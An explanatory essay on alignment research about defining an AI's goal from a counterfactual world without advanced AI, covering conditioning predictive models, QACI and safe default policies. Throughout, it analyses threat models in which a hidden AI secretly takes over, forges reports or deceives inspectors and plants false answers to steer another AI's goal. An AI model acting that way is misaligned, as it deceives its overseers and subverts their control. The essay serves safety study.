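Suppose that advanced AI arrives by the reading date in 90% of possible futures. A collapse of civilisation prevents it in 6%, a treaty in 3% and technical difficulty in 1%. Conditioning on no AI discards the 90% and rescales the remaining 10%, so collapse has a probability of 60%, a treaty 30% and technical difficulty 10%. The focal AI would be serving people for whom collapse was a 6% risk, but it would give 60% of the weight to what survivors of a collapse would ask for. If a third of the collapses left nobody alive to answer, and the designers ignored those futures, the survivors' requests would still get half the weight.

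These figures are only illustrative. But the more certain AI is to arrive, the more drastic the events that could have stopped it, and a later reading date makes this worse. Take the constant rate from the earlier model, in which a new rival arrives at $r = 2$ per year, and add a collapse at $c = 0.01$ per year, or once a century on average. Suppose a collapse prevents AI permanently. The chance that neither has happened by time $T$ is $e^{-(r+c)T}$, and the chance that a collapse has happened, and happened first, is

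$$\frac{c}{r+c}\left(1-e^{-(r+c)T}\right).$$

Conditioning on no AI keeps these two cases and drops the rest. Intervention leaves the chance of a collapse at $1-e^{-cT}$.

| Time until the reading date | Chance of a collapse under intervention | Chance of a collapse under conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 3% |
| Two years | 2% | 21% |
| Three years | 3% | 67% |
| Five years | 5% | 99% |
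| Thirty years | 26% | nearly 100% |

After one year, most worlds without a new AI have just had a slow year, but after five, nearly all that still lack one have collapsed. The collapse also has to happen early if it is to precede a new AI. When it does come first, it happens after $1/(r+c)$ on average, or about six months, so thirty years on, people would typically have lived with the consequences for more than 29 years.

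The table exaggerates the danger because only a collapse can hold AI back for long in this model. If there is a 10% chance that a treaty or some other obstacle keeps $r$ down to 0.05, the thirty-year figure under conditioning falls to about 53%, which is still twice the figure under intervention.

### Choosing what stopped it

Designers could reduce the probability assigned to collapse by specifying a milder cause for the absence of AI. Besides disasters, *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests conditioning on much higher computing prices or on an "AI winter", a period when interest and funding fall sharply. But past AI winters ended, and a condition that rules out AI for thirty years would favour worlds where something more forceful had prevented it.

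A treaty could last longer. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, a council led by the United States and China would oversee the agreement. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored building. (The H100 is a powerful AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course carries more.

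Even this treaty would not satisfy a strict no-AI clause, because it lets people keep using existing AI, and today's chatbots would stay on sale. To get rid of them, governments would need a harsher ban than the draft treaty's, and they would have to impose it on more than a billion users instead of a few laboratories.

Enforcement would shape the reference world too. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research. Inspectors could interview researchers, give them polygraph tests, run sting operations and monitor their work computers, and offenders might go to prison. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter most number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so most of the population might never meet an inspector. A complete ban would be difficult because about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing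 capacity than eight H100s provide, and Scher considers research on that scale effectively impossible to detect. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level.

A ban that leaky might not last thirty years, so assuming that a ban succeeded makes it more likely to have been a strict one. Suppose governments are equally likely to adopt a lenient ban, which keeps advanced AI away until the reading date 10% of the time, or a strict ban, which does so 60% of the time. If no advanced AI has appeared by then, the chance that people lived under the strict ban is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. Some of them may value the surveillance that kept them safe, while others may want above all to be rid of it. The designers didn't want either attitude to determine what the focal AI does.

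### AI projects that fail for no reason

Under intervention, the designers stipulate that every AI project fails and leave the rest of the world alone, so no war or ban is needed to explain the failures. The focal AI doesn't have to believe that this could happen. Armstrong's *False Thermodynamic Miracles* describes an AI that behaves as if random noise had overwritten a signal, a wildly improbable event, because it cares only about the worlds in which that happened. Similarly, the focal AI could know that AI works and still predict what people would ask for if it didn't.

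The failure is stipulated without a cause, but people in the reference world would still have to live with its effects. On the day after the off-event, chatbots that a billion people relied on produce nonsense. Engineers find that the chips still run every other kind of program. New training runs fail in the same way in California and Beijing. Laboratories spending billions of dollars a quarter go bankrupt, and their investors lose their money.

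People would look for an explanation. Armstrong's *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* uses a murder trial to show how this can go wrong. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that the accused once took part in a street brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he hadn't. If the jurors assume there was no brawl but keep everything they heard in court, they have to explain why the journalist and the judge spoke as though there had been one. A conspiracy would explain it, and since people don't usually conspire to frame the guilty, the jurors conclude that the accused is innocent, which the judge didn't intend.

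People in the reference world would be in much the same position as those jurors. Some would suspect sabotage by a foreign government, and a country that blamed its enemy might ask the focal AI for weapons. Others would believe that God had intervened. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that people in a sufficiently unlikely situation might decide that they are in a simulation, even if they see no inconsistencies. Its example is a simulated Bill Gates who gives an interview, realises that somebody is using his answers to run a company, and may react unpredictably.

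People who had read the focal AI's design would have unusually good reason to suspect they were in a simulation, because its designers said they would consult a world in which all AI fails. This suspicion might help if voters took more care over a request they thought somebody would carry out, but they might first ask for the simulation to be kept running.

Armstrong also considers changing the evidence along with the fact. The jurors would imagine the closest world in which there was no brawl and nobody in court had mentioned one. For the no-AI clause, that would mean a world in which AI research runs into diminishing returns over several years and people conclude that the problem is harder than it looked. This is the most sensible reading of the clause, because collapse is as likely as it ordinarily would be and nobody has to explain a miracle.

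To exclude all advanced AI, designers would need some measure of how close two worlds are, which Armstrong leaves for later work. They would also have to account for the chatbots that already exist. If learning algorithms had stalled before anyone could build a chatbot, either the history of the field or the behaviour of the algorithms would have to be different. Chatbots and many weather models rely on similar methods, and it isn't obvious which of them would exist in that world. A reader of Rubi and Johannes's post suggested a smaller change, in which oracles exist but something like a law of nature prevents anyone from reading their predictions. That world might resemble ours more closely than one without oracles, but its inhabitants would have just as much to explain.

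Garrabrant offers a procedure that excludes AI without making a collapse more likely. To apply it to the clause, the designers start by drawing a possible future. If AI arrives in, say, year 8, they replace that future with one drawn from those in which neither AI nor a collapse has happened by year 8, and follow the new one from there. They repeat this until they reach the reading date or a collapse. In Alice's case, the median time until the war returns to its original 50 years. The procedure also doesn't require AI projects to fail mysteriously, because each replacement is a future in which AI hasn't arrived yet.

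The procedure works well for Alice because her two dates are independent. A commenter on the post objected that the meaning of the result is unclear when AI and war depend on the same things, such as the pace of technology. Suppose technical progress is fast in half of all futures and slow in the other half, and AI arrives before year 10 in every fast one. Any replacement drawn after year 10 will then be a slow future. The reference world will therefore have slow progress in general, perhaps even in medicine, although the designers meant only to remove AI.

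### Whether the answer would be worth having

The drawbacks of an AI-free world depend partly on how people came to live in it. Survivors of a collapse would be poorer than the people the focal AI actually serves, and many would be grieving. Evidence on wars and pandemics suggests they might also care more about security. Some of their requests would make no sense in the actual world. If they asked the focal AI to get the power grid working, it could confirm that the actual grid already works and treat the request as fulfilled.

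Ignorance is a problem under every version of the clause. People in the actual world have learned from years of use that chatbots can flatter them, misread instructions and state false things with confidence. People in the reference world would be writing instructions for a kind of machine they had never used, or hadn't used for thirty years. Rubi and Johannes suggest that a world without AI might still produce useful research on making AI safe, but wouldn't produce good policies for delaying it. People's requests would probably be uneven in a similar way. They could say which diseases they fear and how they want their parents cared for, but would have much less to say about whether children should learn from machines, who should get the profits from automation, or how the focal AI should deal with its rivals. The focal AI would need guidance on all of these as soon as it started work.

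People in the reference world would also know less science. If researchers in the actual world use AI to discover that a disease has a preventable cause, people in the reference world may never find out, and may use their one request to ask for an expensive treatment. The designers could reduce this problem by asking for broad aims, such as less illness, and leaving the method to the focal AI. That would help with facts people lack, but not with values they could form only through experience.

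In return, the clause rules out every kind of rival at once. If no advanced AI exists, the archive company has no assistant to shift the vote, no hostile system can write the request, and two focal AIs can't fill in each other's envelopes. The designers also don't need to work out which AI influence counts as learning and which as distortion. Advertisers, politicians and teachers would still influence people, but societies have long experience with them.

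An AI-free world is also fairly familiar, since ChatGPT came out in 2022 and most adults formed their values before then. The focal AI could draw on a long record of how people lived, argued and changed their minds without advanced AI, but it has no comparable record of people who have taken advice from advanced AI for thirty years. Its predictions might therefore be more reliable in some respects for an AI-free world than for one with advanced AI, as long as the AI-free world resembled the recent past more than a ruin or a police state.

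If the reading date is one year away, conditioning has small side effects. In the model above, it raises the chance of a collapse from 1% to 3%. It excludes new rivals, though not the chatbots people already have. If the reading date is thirty years away, conditioning mostly replaces the influence of rival AI with the influence of whatever disaster or ban prevented it. Designers who want decades of reflection without AI would do better to stipulate that the technology reached a limit, and to accept instructions from people with little or no experience of it.

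## Why a very unlikely condition can point back to a hidden AI

Designers can stipulate that AI research reached a limit only if the focal AI can accept a bare fact as a starting point. The systems best suited to predicting people learn from records of the world, such as text, images and sensor readings. The obvious way to describe a hypothetical world to such a system is to give it more records of the same kind.

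*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, treats a language model as a predictor of what "cameras" will record. A language model's camera is the whole process that turns events into internet text and then into training data. If designers supply an observation, the model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced it and predicts what comes next.

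An observation can suggest something that isn't true. Suppose a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, and the recording would look the same. Designers can condition on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there. Similarly, they can supply news reports that an earthquake has ruined the world's chip factories, but they can't condition on the fact that no advanced AI exists.

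The predictor's inference runs backwards in time as well as forwards. Anyone who learns that people will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow should conclude that it is already there. The conclusion also depends on what else could have produced the observation. An exceptionally strong game of chess pointed to exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly pointed to a computer.

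A report that AI research has stopped everywhere might likewise point to a *hidden AI*, a rival AI already at work without people's knowledge, which arranged the events or forged the reports. Its motive would be to influence another world where someone will act on the result, the same motive that could lead a rival to write the request on purpose. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub [Hubinger], 2022) describes an AI that has secretly taken over the world and spends a thousand years getting people to produce fake safety research, in case someone elsewhere is simulating its world and will copy the results. An AI with galaxies at its disposal would need only a tiny fraction of its resources to do this.

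### How the odds change

Let $H$ be the statement that a hidden AI exists and $C$ the condition that the designers supply. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(H \mid C)}{P(\text{not } H \mid C)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(C \mid H)}{P(C \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

If the condition arises naturally with probability $x$, the denominator of the last fraction is $x$. If a hidden AI would always produce it, the numerator is 1. The condition therefore multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by $1/x$.

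Suppose the odds of a hidden AI start at 1 to 1,000. Out of 10,010,000 equally likely worlds, 10,000 contain a hidden AI and 10 million don't. A condition with a natural chance of 1 in 100 leaves all 10,000 worlds with a hidden AI and 100,000 of the others, so the odds rise to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. A condition with a natural chance of 1 in 10,000 leaves the same 10,000 worlds but only 1,000 of the others, so the odds rise to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

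The simple calculation makes the strong assumption that a hidden AI would always produce the condition. It might fail to guess which condition the designers will use, lack the means to fake it, or have no interest in other worlds. If it would produce the condition with probability $p$, the odds rise by a factor of $p/x$ instead. If $p$ is 1 in 100, the second condition above brings the odds only to 1 to 10. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts that real hidden AIs wouldn't always know the condition or be able to match it exactly, which makes the method safer than the simple calculation suggests.

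Adam Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors, suggested in a comment on the 2022 post that designers might lower $p$ by choosing their condition at random. Lucassen replied with an example that suggests this gains nothing. Suppose that an earthquake, a fire, a blockade or a bankruptcy could each cripple chip production, that each has a natural chance of 1 in 8, and that no two can happen together. If the designers always pick the earthquake, a hidden AI can prepare one, and the odds of a hidden AI rise by a factor of 8. If they pick one of the four at random, a hidden AI guesses right only a quarter of the time, so the factor is (1/4) ÷ (1/8), or 2. Conditioning on "one of the four happened", which has a natural chance of one half, also gives a factor of 2, so the reduction comes from using a less specific condition. Jermyn accepted the point, though Lucassen wanted a proper proof before giving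 up on randomising.

### A floor under the odds

Since $x$ can't exceed 1, the factor $1/x$ can't be less than 1. So if a hidden AI can fake anything, no condition on the future can lower the predictor's estimate of the probability that one exists. Even if designers add many reports of failed laboratories and abandoned data centres, each report is at least as likely in a world where a hidden AI is producing them as in a world without one.

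The risk depends on the predictor's estimates, which the designers may not know. For example, the designers might put the chance of a nuclear war at 1 in 100 and accept a 9% risk of a hidden AI. If the predictor has a better model of international politics and puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, the designers have unknowingly accepted a 91% risk. They may be able to find out the predictor's estimate beforehand when a condition concerns the future, but this is harder when the condition contradicts the present.

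Uncertainty about other laboratories raises the minimum probability that a predictor should give to a hidden AI. Suppose it gives each of ten laboratories an independent 0.5% chance of having a dangerous AI that nobody has noticed. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, which is odds of roughly 1 to 19. A condition with a natural chance of 1 in 100 then makes a hidden AI about five times as likely as not. Outsiders can't easily rule such systems out, because companies use new models internally before announcing them. To be a hidden AI in the full sense, an unannounced model would also have to act without its developer noticing, but a predictor that learns from public text has little evidence about either unannounced models or hidden AIs.

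Reading the answer from the past would lower this floor, though with drawbacks. It wouldn't lower a second floor, which comes from the possibility that a simulation produced the predictor's data. Whoever ran the simulation could produce any observation at any date. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that choosing better conditions can't solve this problem and that designers would probably need to inspect the predictor's internal workings.

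### Earthquakes, solar flares and war

Without a condition that holds AI back, predicting the future is safe mainly when people are already safe because dangerous AI is unlikely to appear. If such AI is likely to appear, the predictor will probably predict its output. Hubinger and his co-authors therefore look for conditions, desirable or not, that would slow AI a great deal without being very improbable.

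The mildest option is to predict only the near future, which gives other developers little time to build a rival AI. This works badly if the designers also want a lot to happen in that time. A full solution to AI safety within a year would be so surprising that a hidden AI might be the best explanation. The same applies if people in the reference world settle centuries-old disagreements within a few months.

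A natural disaster could destroy chip factories, a diplomatic crisis could cut supply chains, or computing could become much more expensive. These supply shocks would affect AI more than most of life, so people's wishes might not change much. But existing chips would keep working, and companies would rebuild the factories within years. An AI winter would disrupt the rest of life even less, although a sudden loss of interest in AI probably seems less natural in 2026 than it did when the paper came out.

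The predictor receives only reports of a catastrophic solar flare, so a hidden AI might forge them even though no AI can cause a flare.

The most drastic suggestion is an all-out nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to work for a long time without another AI appearing. The paper points out that nuclear war isn't very unlikely, and that the survivors' research could be useful here even if they never got to apply it. That makes sense for research, because a proof is valid whatever its authors have lived through, but much less sense for a goal, because survivors' experiences affect what they want.

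Designers can make any of these conditions more likely by leaving out detail. "Something kept chips scarce for five years" is more likely than any particular earthquake, and james.lucassen and evhub recommend the broadest condition that still serves the designers' purpose.

### A new AI during a long wait

Even if no hidden AI exists at the start, somebody may build one during the predicted years. james.lucassen and evhub suggest that ten predicted years might be fine, but that a thousand would probably include a hostile AI. A condition that slows AI makes it less likely that somebody builds one in that time but more likely that a hidden one already exists, so designers have to weigh the two risks together.

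The table uses illustrative figures. The odds of a hidden AI start at 1 to 1,000. With no condition, there is a 5% chance each year that a new hostile AI starts. A chip shortage with a natural chance of 1 in 10 cuts this to 1% a year, and a disaster with a natural chance of 1 in 1,000 cuts it to zero. Each entry is the chance that the predicted world contains a hostile AI, hidden or new, by the end of the period.

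| Condition | One year | Ten years | One hundred years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Chip shortage | 2% | 10% | 64% |
| Disaster | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The disaster immediately makes the odds of a hidden AI even, and they stay even however long people wait. The chip shortage is much safer for a year or a decade. Over a century the disaster is slightly safer, but only because everything else does so badly. The table also makes the generous assumption that the shortage lasts a hundred years. No condition in the table is safe for a century, and designers who want to give people a very long time to think face the same difficulty.

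### When a condition is still worth using

A risk of one half would rule out most plans, but it may be lower than the risk of doing nothing. james.lucassen and evhub compare predicting the results of a plan with carrying it out. They call a world "natural" if it contains no manipulative AI. Let $n$ be the probability that a world predicted without an added condition is natural, given that the actual world is natural. Let $c$ be the probability that the plan would succeed if people carried it out.

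The designers condition on success. A share $nc$ of possible worlds is natural and meets that condition. A share $1-n$ contains a hidden AI, which always meets it. The chance that the predicted success is genuine is therefore

$$\frac{nc}{nc + 1 - n}.$$

Suppose $n$ is 0.9 and the plan has a 10% chance of working. The formula gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.1), or about 47%. If a genuine success always produces usable instructions, copying them from a predicted world works nearly five times as often as trying the plan. But if the plan has a 95% chance of working, the formula gives only about 90%, so people should carry out the plan themselves.

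Prediction does better when $c$ is below $2 - 1/n$. That limit is 0.89 when $n$ is 0.9 and falls to 0 when $n$ is 0.5, so prediction never helps if a hidden AI is at least as likely as not. For a reference world, $c$ might be the chance that people get thirty years to think without rival AI. If that chance is 1% and $n$ is 0.99, the request has about an even chance of coming from them.

Breaking a very unlikely condition into parts can help. If $n$ is 0.9 and a plan needs two independent steps that each have a 1% chance, predicting both in one world gives a genuine result only 0.09% of the time. Predicting each step in a separate world gives two genuine results 0.68% of the time. Researchers can split conditions this way because they can combine a proof from one world with an experiment from another. The method doesn't help designers who want to know what people would ask for after thirty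 years of both peace and freedom from AI, because the same people have to experience both.

### From predicted text to a goal

These calculations are all about text that people read from a predictor, and the 2022 post assumes that one text from a hidden AI is enough to defeat its readers. But a focal AI doesn't need to show its prediction to anyone. It takes the predicted request as its goal, so the danger is that a hidden AI wrote the request.

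The argument carries over if the focal AI has to infer the reference world from evidence. Suppose the designers define that world as one where the launch log records that the gas blocked the signal, which happens naturally once in 10,000 launches. A hidden AI that wanted to write the request could forge the log whenever it liked. If the odds that a hidden AI is at work start at 1 to 1,000, they rise to 10 to 1 in the reference world. They would rise only to 1 to 10 if the off-event happened once in 100 launches, which is another reason to follow Christiano's advice to avoid very rare events.

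The result is different if the goal refers to the gas itself. If no AI can influence the noise, the gas blocks the signal once in 10,000 launches whether or not a hidden AI exists. Both probabilities in Bayes' rule are $x$, so they cancel and the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a variant of the counterfactual oracle in which a random number generator decides whether people ignore the answer. No AI can control a truly random number, but observations can't establish that it was truly random, since a hidden AI might have hacked the generator or tricked people about what the generator was.

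The no-AI clause is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that inspectors everywhere have certified the absence of AI, a hidden AI could satisfy it by deceiving them. If it means that there is in fact no AI, worlds with a hidden AI don't qualify, though worlds with collapsed civilisations still do. If the designers stipulate the reference world, the focal AI has no surprising event to explain and no reason to infer a hidden cause. A hidden AI then remains as likely as it was before if the stipulation covers only the wire, but is ruled out if the stipulation also removes every advanced AI.

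Two features of a goal definition reduce the danger even when the argument applies. First, the focal AI can keep investigating. The reference world shares its history with the actual world up to the off-event, so evidence that no hidden AI existed on launch day applies to both. If years of investigation cut the starting odds to 1 in a million, even the forged log would raise them only to 1 in 100. A hidden AI would try to avoid discovery, but if one existed on launch day, people in the actual world would already have a more urgent problem than the wording of a goal.

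Second, a hidden AI's request needn't replace everyone else's. If a focal AI assigns a 9% chance that a hidden AI wrote the request, it gives that request 9% of the weight. This helps only if the designers put all requests on the same scale, as they had to do with the office program's request about the servers.

### Getting from reports to facts

A stipulation protects the designers only if the focal AI interprets "no advanced AI exists" as they do. Suppose it learned the phrase from examples that people had labelled. People label what they can see, so the examples would fit "nobody has detected an advanced AI" equally well. If the focal AI learned that meaning instead, the stipulation would not rule out hidden AIs. Researchers call the general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*: getting a model to report what it has inferred about the world, not just what its cameras will show. Hubinger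 and his co-authors assume that nobody has solved it.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer in their 2026 design for a predictor with no stake in the outcome. Its training data would distinguish facts from claims. A newspaper story would enter as "this paper reported that the factories burned down", while "the factories burned down" would be a separate statement whose truth the predictor has to estimate. To explain why a source asserted something, the predictor must consider whether the assertion is true. They expect it to learn the intended meaning of the separate statement because one fact can explain many reports, in different languages and from different people. Designers could then put the fact itself into a question instead of several news stories.

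The design also includes something close to the stipulation that a goal definition needs. The predictor must treat the release of its own answers as an intervention, which may change its estimates of the future but not of the past. If the predictor treated an off-event the same way, a blocked signal would not change its estimate of the odds of a hidden AI. However, the paper requires this only for the predictor's own answers, and it gives requirements for the data but no finished method for preparing them.

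Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of latent knowledge, because a model might hold beliefs that it can't put into words. They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor that gives too much weight to a hidden malicious agent. But "too much" means more than the evidence warrants, and in the calculation with the launch log, the evidence warrants odds of 10 to 1. An honest predictor would therefore report those odds, and the designers could at least see the danger if they asked about it.

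Even with a correct stipulation, the focal AI would still have to predict what happens next, and past observations may not be enough to settle that. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives an example of two causal models that fit exactly the same observations but imply different best decisions once somebody intervenes. Similarly, two models of the public might fit everything people have done so far but predict different requests in a world where AI had failed.

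Experiments could test some of this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes giving language models less and less likely premises, such as that AI chip production has fallen sharply, that all AIs have spontaneously melted, or that it is now ancient Greece, and watching how their predictions change. It also suggests telling a model that a very advanced technology exists and asking whether people or an AI built it. The paper's own evidence is slight. An early GPT-3.5 model, continuing an article about the future of AI, ended by saying that an AI had written the article, but the model's training to follow instructions may have biased it towards saying so.

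Such experiments could also check a more precise prediction from the calculation. If natural explanations remain much more likely than a hidden AI, and a hidden AI could fake either premise equally well, then making a premise a hundred times less likely should make a hidden AI about a hundred times more likely in the model's estimate. A model that treated the unlikely premise as fiction, or ignored it, wouldn't show that pattern. It would avoid predicting a hidden AI, but it would also fail to predict the world that the designers had described.

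## Other ways to protect the answer

Designers who don't want to describe a whole world without advanced AI can keep the rivals and either give them less time to act or put the people who answer out of their reach.

### Taking the answer early

If the reading date is within hours or days of the off-event, few new rivals can appear in time. At the earlier model's rate of two a year, a new one has about a 0.5% chance of arriving in the first day and a 4% chance in the first week. A war or an epidemic is also unlikely to begin and change people's minds that quickly. Chatbots already on sale would still be available, but the archive company's assistant would have days rather than years to win voters over.

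People would also have only days to think, right after a failed launch, and somebody who votes that evening may mostly be reacting to the failure. Designers could hold the debate before launch instead. If people spent a year on the request in the actual world, they would need the days after the off-event only to confirm it. But rivals in the actual world would gain a year too. And once people had settled on a request, the designers could give it directly to the focal AI, and the reference world would add only a few days to amend it.

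Early reading therefore suits modest requests that people already agree on, but suits ambitious ones only if a short answer can somehow convey years of thought.

### One week, many times over

In October 2022, Tamsin Leake, who works at the research group Orthogonal, proposed a way to do that called the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI). It gets years of thought out of a single week. Her fuller explanation, from 2023, is written as a conversation between characters from the anime series *Evangelion*.

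Before the focal AI's launch, a user's computer fills a very large file with random data, and the user looks at it. In the actual world the file is noise, so the user has nothing to answer. If it had contained a readable question, the user would have spent about a week on it and saved an answer in a second file. The focal AI takes its goal from what that second file would have contained.

The random file works as an address. It is so long that it almost certainly occurs nowhere else, so a mathematical definition can use it to pick out one computer at one time. Leake and Persson wrote that definition out. It searches for two programs. One of them, $f$, splits the complete state of the world $\omega$ into the file $b$ and everything else, $\tau$. The other, $g$, puts the world back together with a different file $b'$ in place of the original:

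$$f(\omega) = (b, \tau), \qquad g(b', \tau) = \omega'.$$

The definition gives more weight to simple, fast programs, and to altered worlds that share most of their past with the original. It then searches the future of $\omega'$ for the answer.

Replacing the file is an intervention. Conditioning wouldn't work here, because the chance that a gigabyte of random data spells out one particular question is 1 in 2 to the power of 8 billion. By the odds calculation for hidden AIs, almost any other explanation would be more likely. QACI doesn't need an off-event either, because the definition requires the answer to come before the focal AI. Nothing the focal AI does after launch can persuade the user as they were a year earlier.

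A week isn't long enough to work out what a powerful AI should do, so Leake lets the user continue the work over repeated rounds. Instead of a final answer, the user can save a formula that contains a new question for the same week, with notes on progress so far. In the next round, the same person starts again on the same Monday, with the notes but no memory of earlier rounds. This continues until an answer opens with an agreed phrase such as "okay, i'm done for sure:", followed by a rule for scoring the focal AI's possible actions.

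Thirty years of thought would take about 1,565 rounds. During that time nobody ages, no government falls, and no laboratory gets more than a week closer to building a rival. But the user can't run an experiment that takes longer than a week, or find out how growing up with AI affects children. Everything learned has to fit into the notes. A gigabyte holds about a billion letters, so the tighter limit is how much a person can read and absorb in a few days.

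Accidents add up over a long chain. If the user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling ill, being hit by a truck or saving gibberish in any round, a single chain of 1,565 rounds has only a 21% chance of reaching the end. Leake proposes asking several copies of the user in each round and letting the next round compare their work. With three copies that fail independently, the chance that all three ever fail in the same round is less than 2 in a million. Extra copies don't help against a bad idea that every copy finds convincing, because the notes would carry it forward.

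### A rival AI inside the week

Leake warns that any AI launched after the question appears, whether the focal AI or another, could fill its surroundings with false answers in the right format. The search would then find those instead of the user's. She proposes accepting only the earliest match. If the user saves an answer on Sunday and a rival arrives three months later, the search will still find the user's answer, however many false ones the rival plants.

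The same rule favours the rival if it arrives during the week. An AI launched on Wednesday can save an answer that night, which becomes the earliest match. Leake and Persson also require each answer to begin with a signature, a string of about 270 megabytes computed from the answer and the question by a procedure designed to require a lot of computation. The signature distinguishes answers from stray data in the search, but the procedure isn't secret, so a capable rival could probably run it too. Leake lists an AI launched within the interval as a problem that still needs work.

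Chaining probably doesn't bring back all the danger of a late reading date, because every round is the same week. If no laboratory was close to launching a dangerous AI on that Monday, changing one file on one computer probably won't make any of them launch one by Sunday, in any round. If each round instead carried a separate 4% risk of a new rival, 1,565 rounds would be as dangerous as thirty years of ordinary time.

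The designers can also choose a quiet week several years before launch, and they will know how it turned out. If it passed without an AI takeover in the actual world, it would probably have done so in the altered worlds too. (A hidden AI could still have been at work without anyone noticing.)

The main exception is the user, whose week changes with the notes. By round 900, the notes may describe ways of building AI that nobody knew on the original Monday. If the user tries one, or somebody breaks into the user's computer and tries one, a dangerous AI could appear in a week that had been safe. The user could keep the computer offline and follow a rule against building AI during the interval, but would have to follow that rule in every round, even when the notes contain a good argument for breaking it.

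### Whose answer it is

The answer also comes from one person. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* accepts that QACI gives the user the power to implement their own values, and says this is not an issue because it was the aim. Other people might reasonably be more concerned. A committee could take the user's place, but every member would have to spend the week on the question, and the designers would need a rule for settling disagreements.

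A user who had agreed to the plan and then saw readable text in the file would also realise that they probably existed only in an AI's calculation. Leake thinks some people understand such situations well enough to act sensibly in them. This would be hard to test beforehand, although designers could at least rehearse the week with a fake question.

Another objection is that QACI fixes people's values as they were in one week, although people would want to keep changing their minds. Leake replies that a reasonable user would ask for a world in which people can reflect on their values and philosophy can continue, not for anything as specific as making everyone watch the most popular television programme of 2023. She argues that people do want to lock in some things, such as never becoming someone who wants everybody to suffer.

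That is a good reply, but it moves the reflection back into the actual world, where the focal AI is running. If that AI is instructed to follow whatever people conclude, it can again gain by influencing their conclusions. The user would therefore have to specify which kinds of influence to forbid. The designers started with the same problem, although the user would have 1,565 rounds to work on it.

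### Reading from the past

Designers could go back further and use only what people wrote and did before strong AI existed. With a cutoff at the end of 2021, for example, the focal AI would infer what people valued from their letters, novels, elections, court cases and spending. Chatbots released after that date could not have influenced the people who left those records, and a hidden AI is much less likely in 2021 than in 2026. Nobody can go missing either, because the evidence already exists.

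A rival in the actual world could still alter the surviving copies. Paper archives would make that harder, as would digital fingerprints (short codes that change if anyone edits a file) if someone published them before the cutoff.

Getting an answer from the records would be harder, because nobody wrote them as instructions. If a man bought homeopathic pills every winter, he may have valued homeopathy or only wanted to get well. A record of what he did after reading about clinical trials would help to settle which, but for most people no such record exists. People also don't always have one settled set of preferences behind their behaviour. They want incompatible things, and what they want depends on the options in front of them.

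Asking what people in 2021 *would* have said probably wouldn't fill these gaps, because the replaced-file method requires somebody who has agreed to read the file and answer. Someone who found a message from the future on an ordinary computer would probably have dismissed it as spam.

The records also share a drawback with the no-AI clause, since people who had never used a capable chatbot left few opinions about how to treat one. By 2056, no one under 35 would have contributed to a goal fixed in 2021.

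These records would be more useful as a check than as the whole goal. Nearly everyone in 2021 wanted to stay alive, keep their children safe and avoid being ruled by a machine. If a request from some other reference world conflicted with those wishes, the focal AI would have good reason to suspect that something had gone wrong in that world. The check would also block some changes for the better, but probably not many if it covered only very widely shared wishes.

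### A default policy other than "off"

The focal AI doesn't have to be off in the reference world. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the safe default policy involves doing something.

An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially favours rocks, and the user corrects it only when the agent visits. The agent can also step on squares that change the reward function directly. An ordinary agent uses them to get rewarded for both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything. The safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

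If the default policy had been to do nothing, the agent would never have reached the user, so the reward function would still have favoured rocks and the agent would have collected them. People often have to see a system at work before they can tell what is wrong with its goal, which is an argument for letting the focal AI do something in the reference world. A harmless, limited version could answer questions and show people its plans, so that they would be writing instructions for a kind of machine they knew.

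A more ambitious policy would have the focal AI spend thirty years watching for dangerous rivals and shutting them down, while otherwise leaving people alone. This goes far beyond Everitt and colleagues' safe policy, which is meant to influence the user as little as possible.

The guard would have to be extremely reliable. If two rivals a year try to get started, it faces about 60 in thirty years. If it has a 95% chance of stopping each one, about three get through on average, and the chance that it stops them all is only about 5%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.8% chance of stopping each one. Fixed rules written before launch are unlikely to do that well against rivals that can study them. A guard that adapts to its opponents would do better, but it needs a goal that is safe to pursue for thirty years, and the designers are using the reference world because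 they don't have such a goal.

The guard would also influence the answer. The focal AI in the actual world couldn't exploit this, because the policy is fixed, but the designers could affect the answer through the policy they choose. If they tell the guard to shut down persuasive assistants, the archive company loses the assistants that sell for it. If they make an exception for their own company's assistant, voters hear mostly from that one. Even with a completely fair guard, people would spend thirty years living under a powerful AI that watches everybody, and they might come to find this reassuring or intolerable.

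### Letting people cancel the arrangement

Everitt and colleagues also suggest a way to limit the damage if the reference world leads to a bad answer. At each moment, the agent plans as if its current way of learning the goal will stay the same, even though people may replace it. It therefore has no reason to prevent a replacement or to bring one about. If the goal from the reference world causes trouble, users can switch the agent to the currently installed reward function, which they can edit directly.

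This would address the earlier complaint that objections in the actual world make no difference. If the focal AI started sorting the archive and nearly everybody was dismayed, they could stop it. People could also use the same switch to pass on what they had learned from living with the focal AI.
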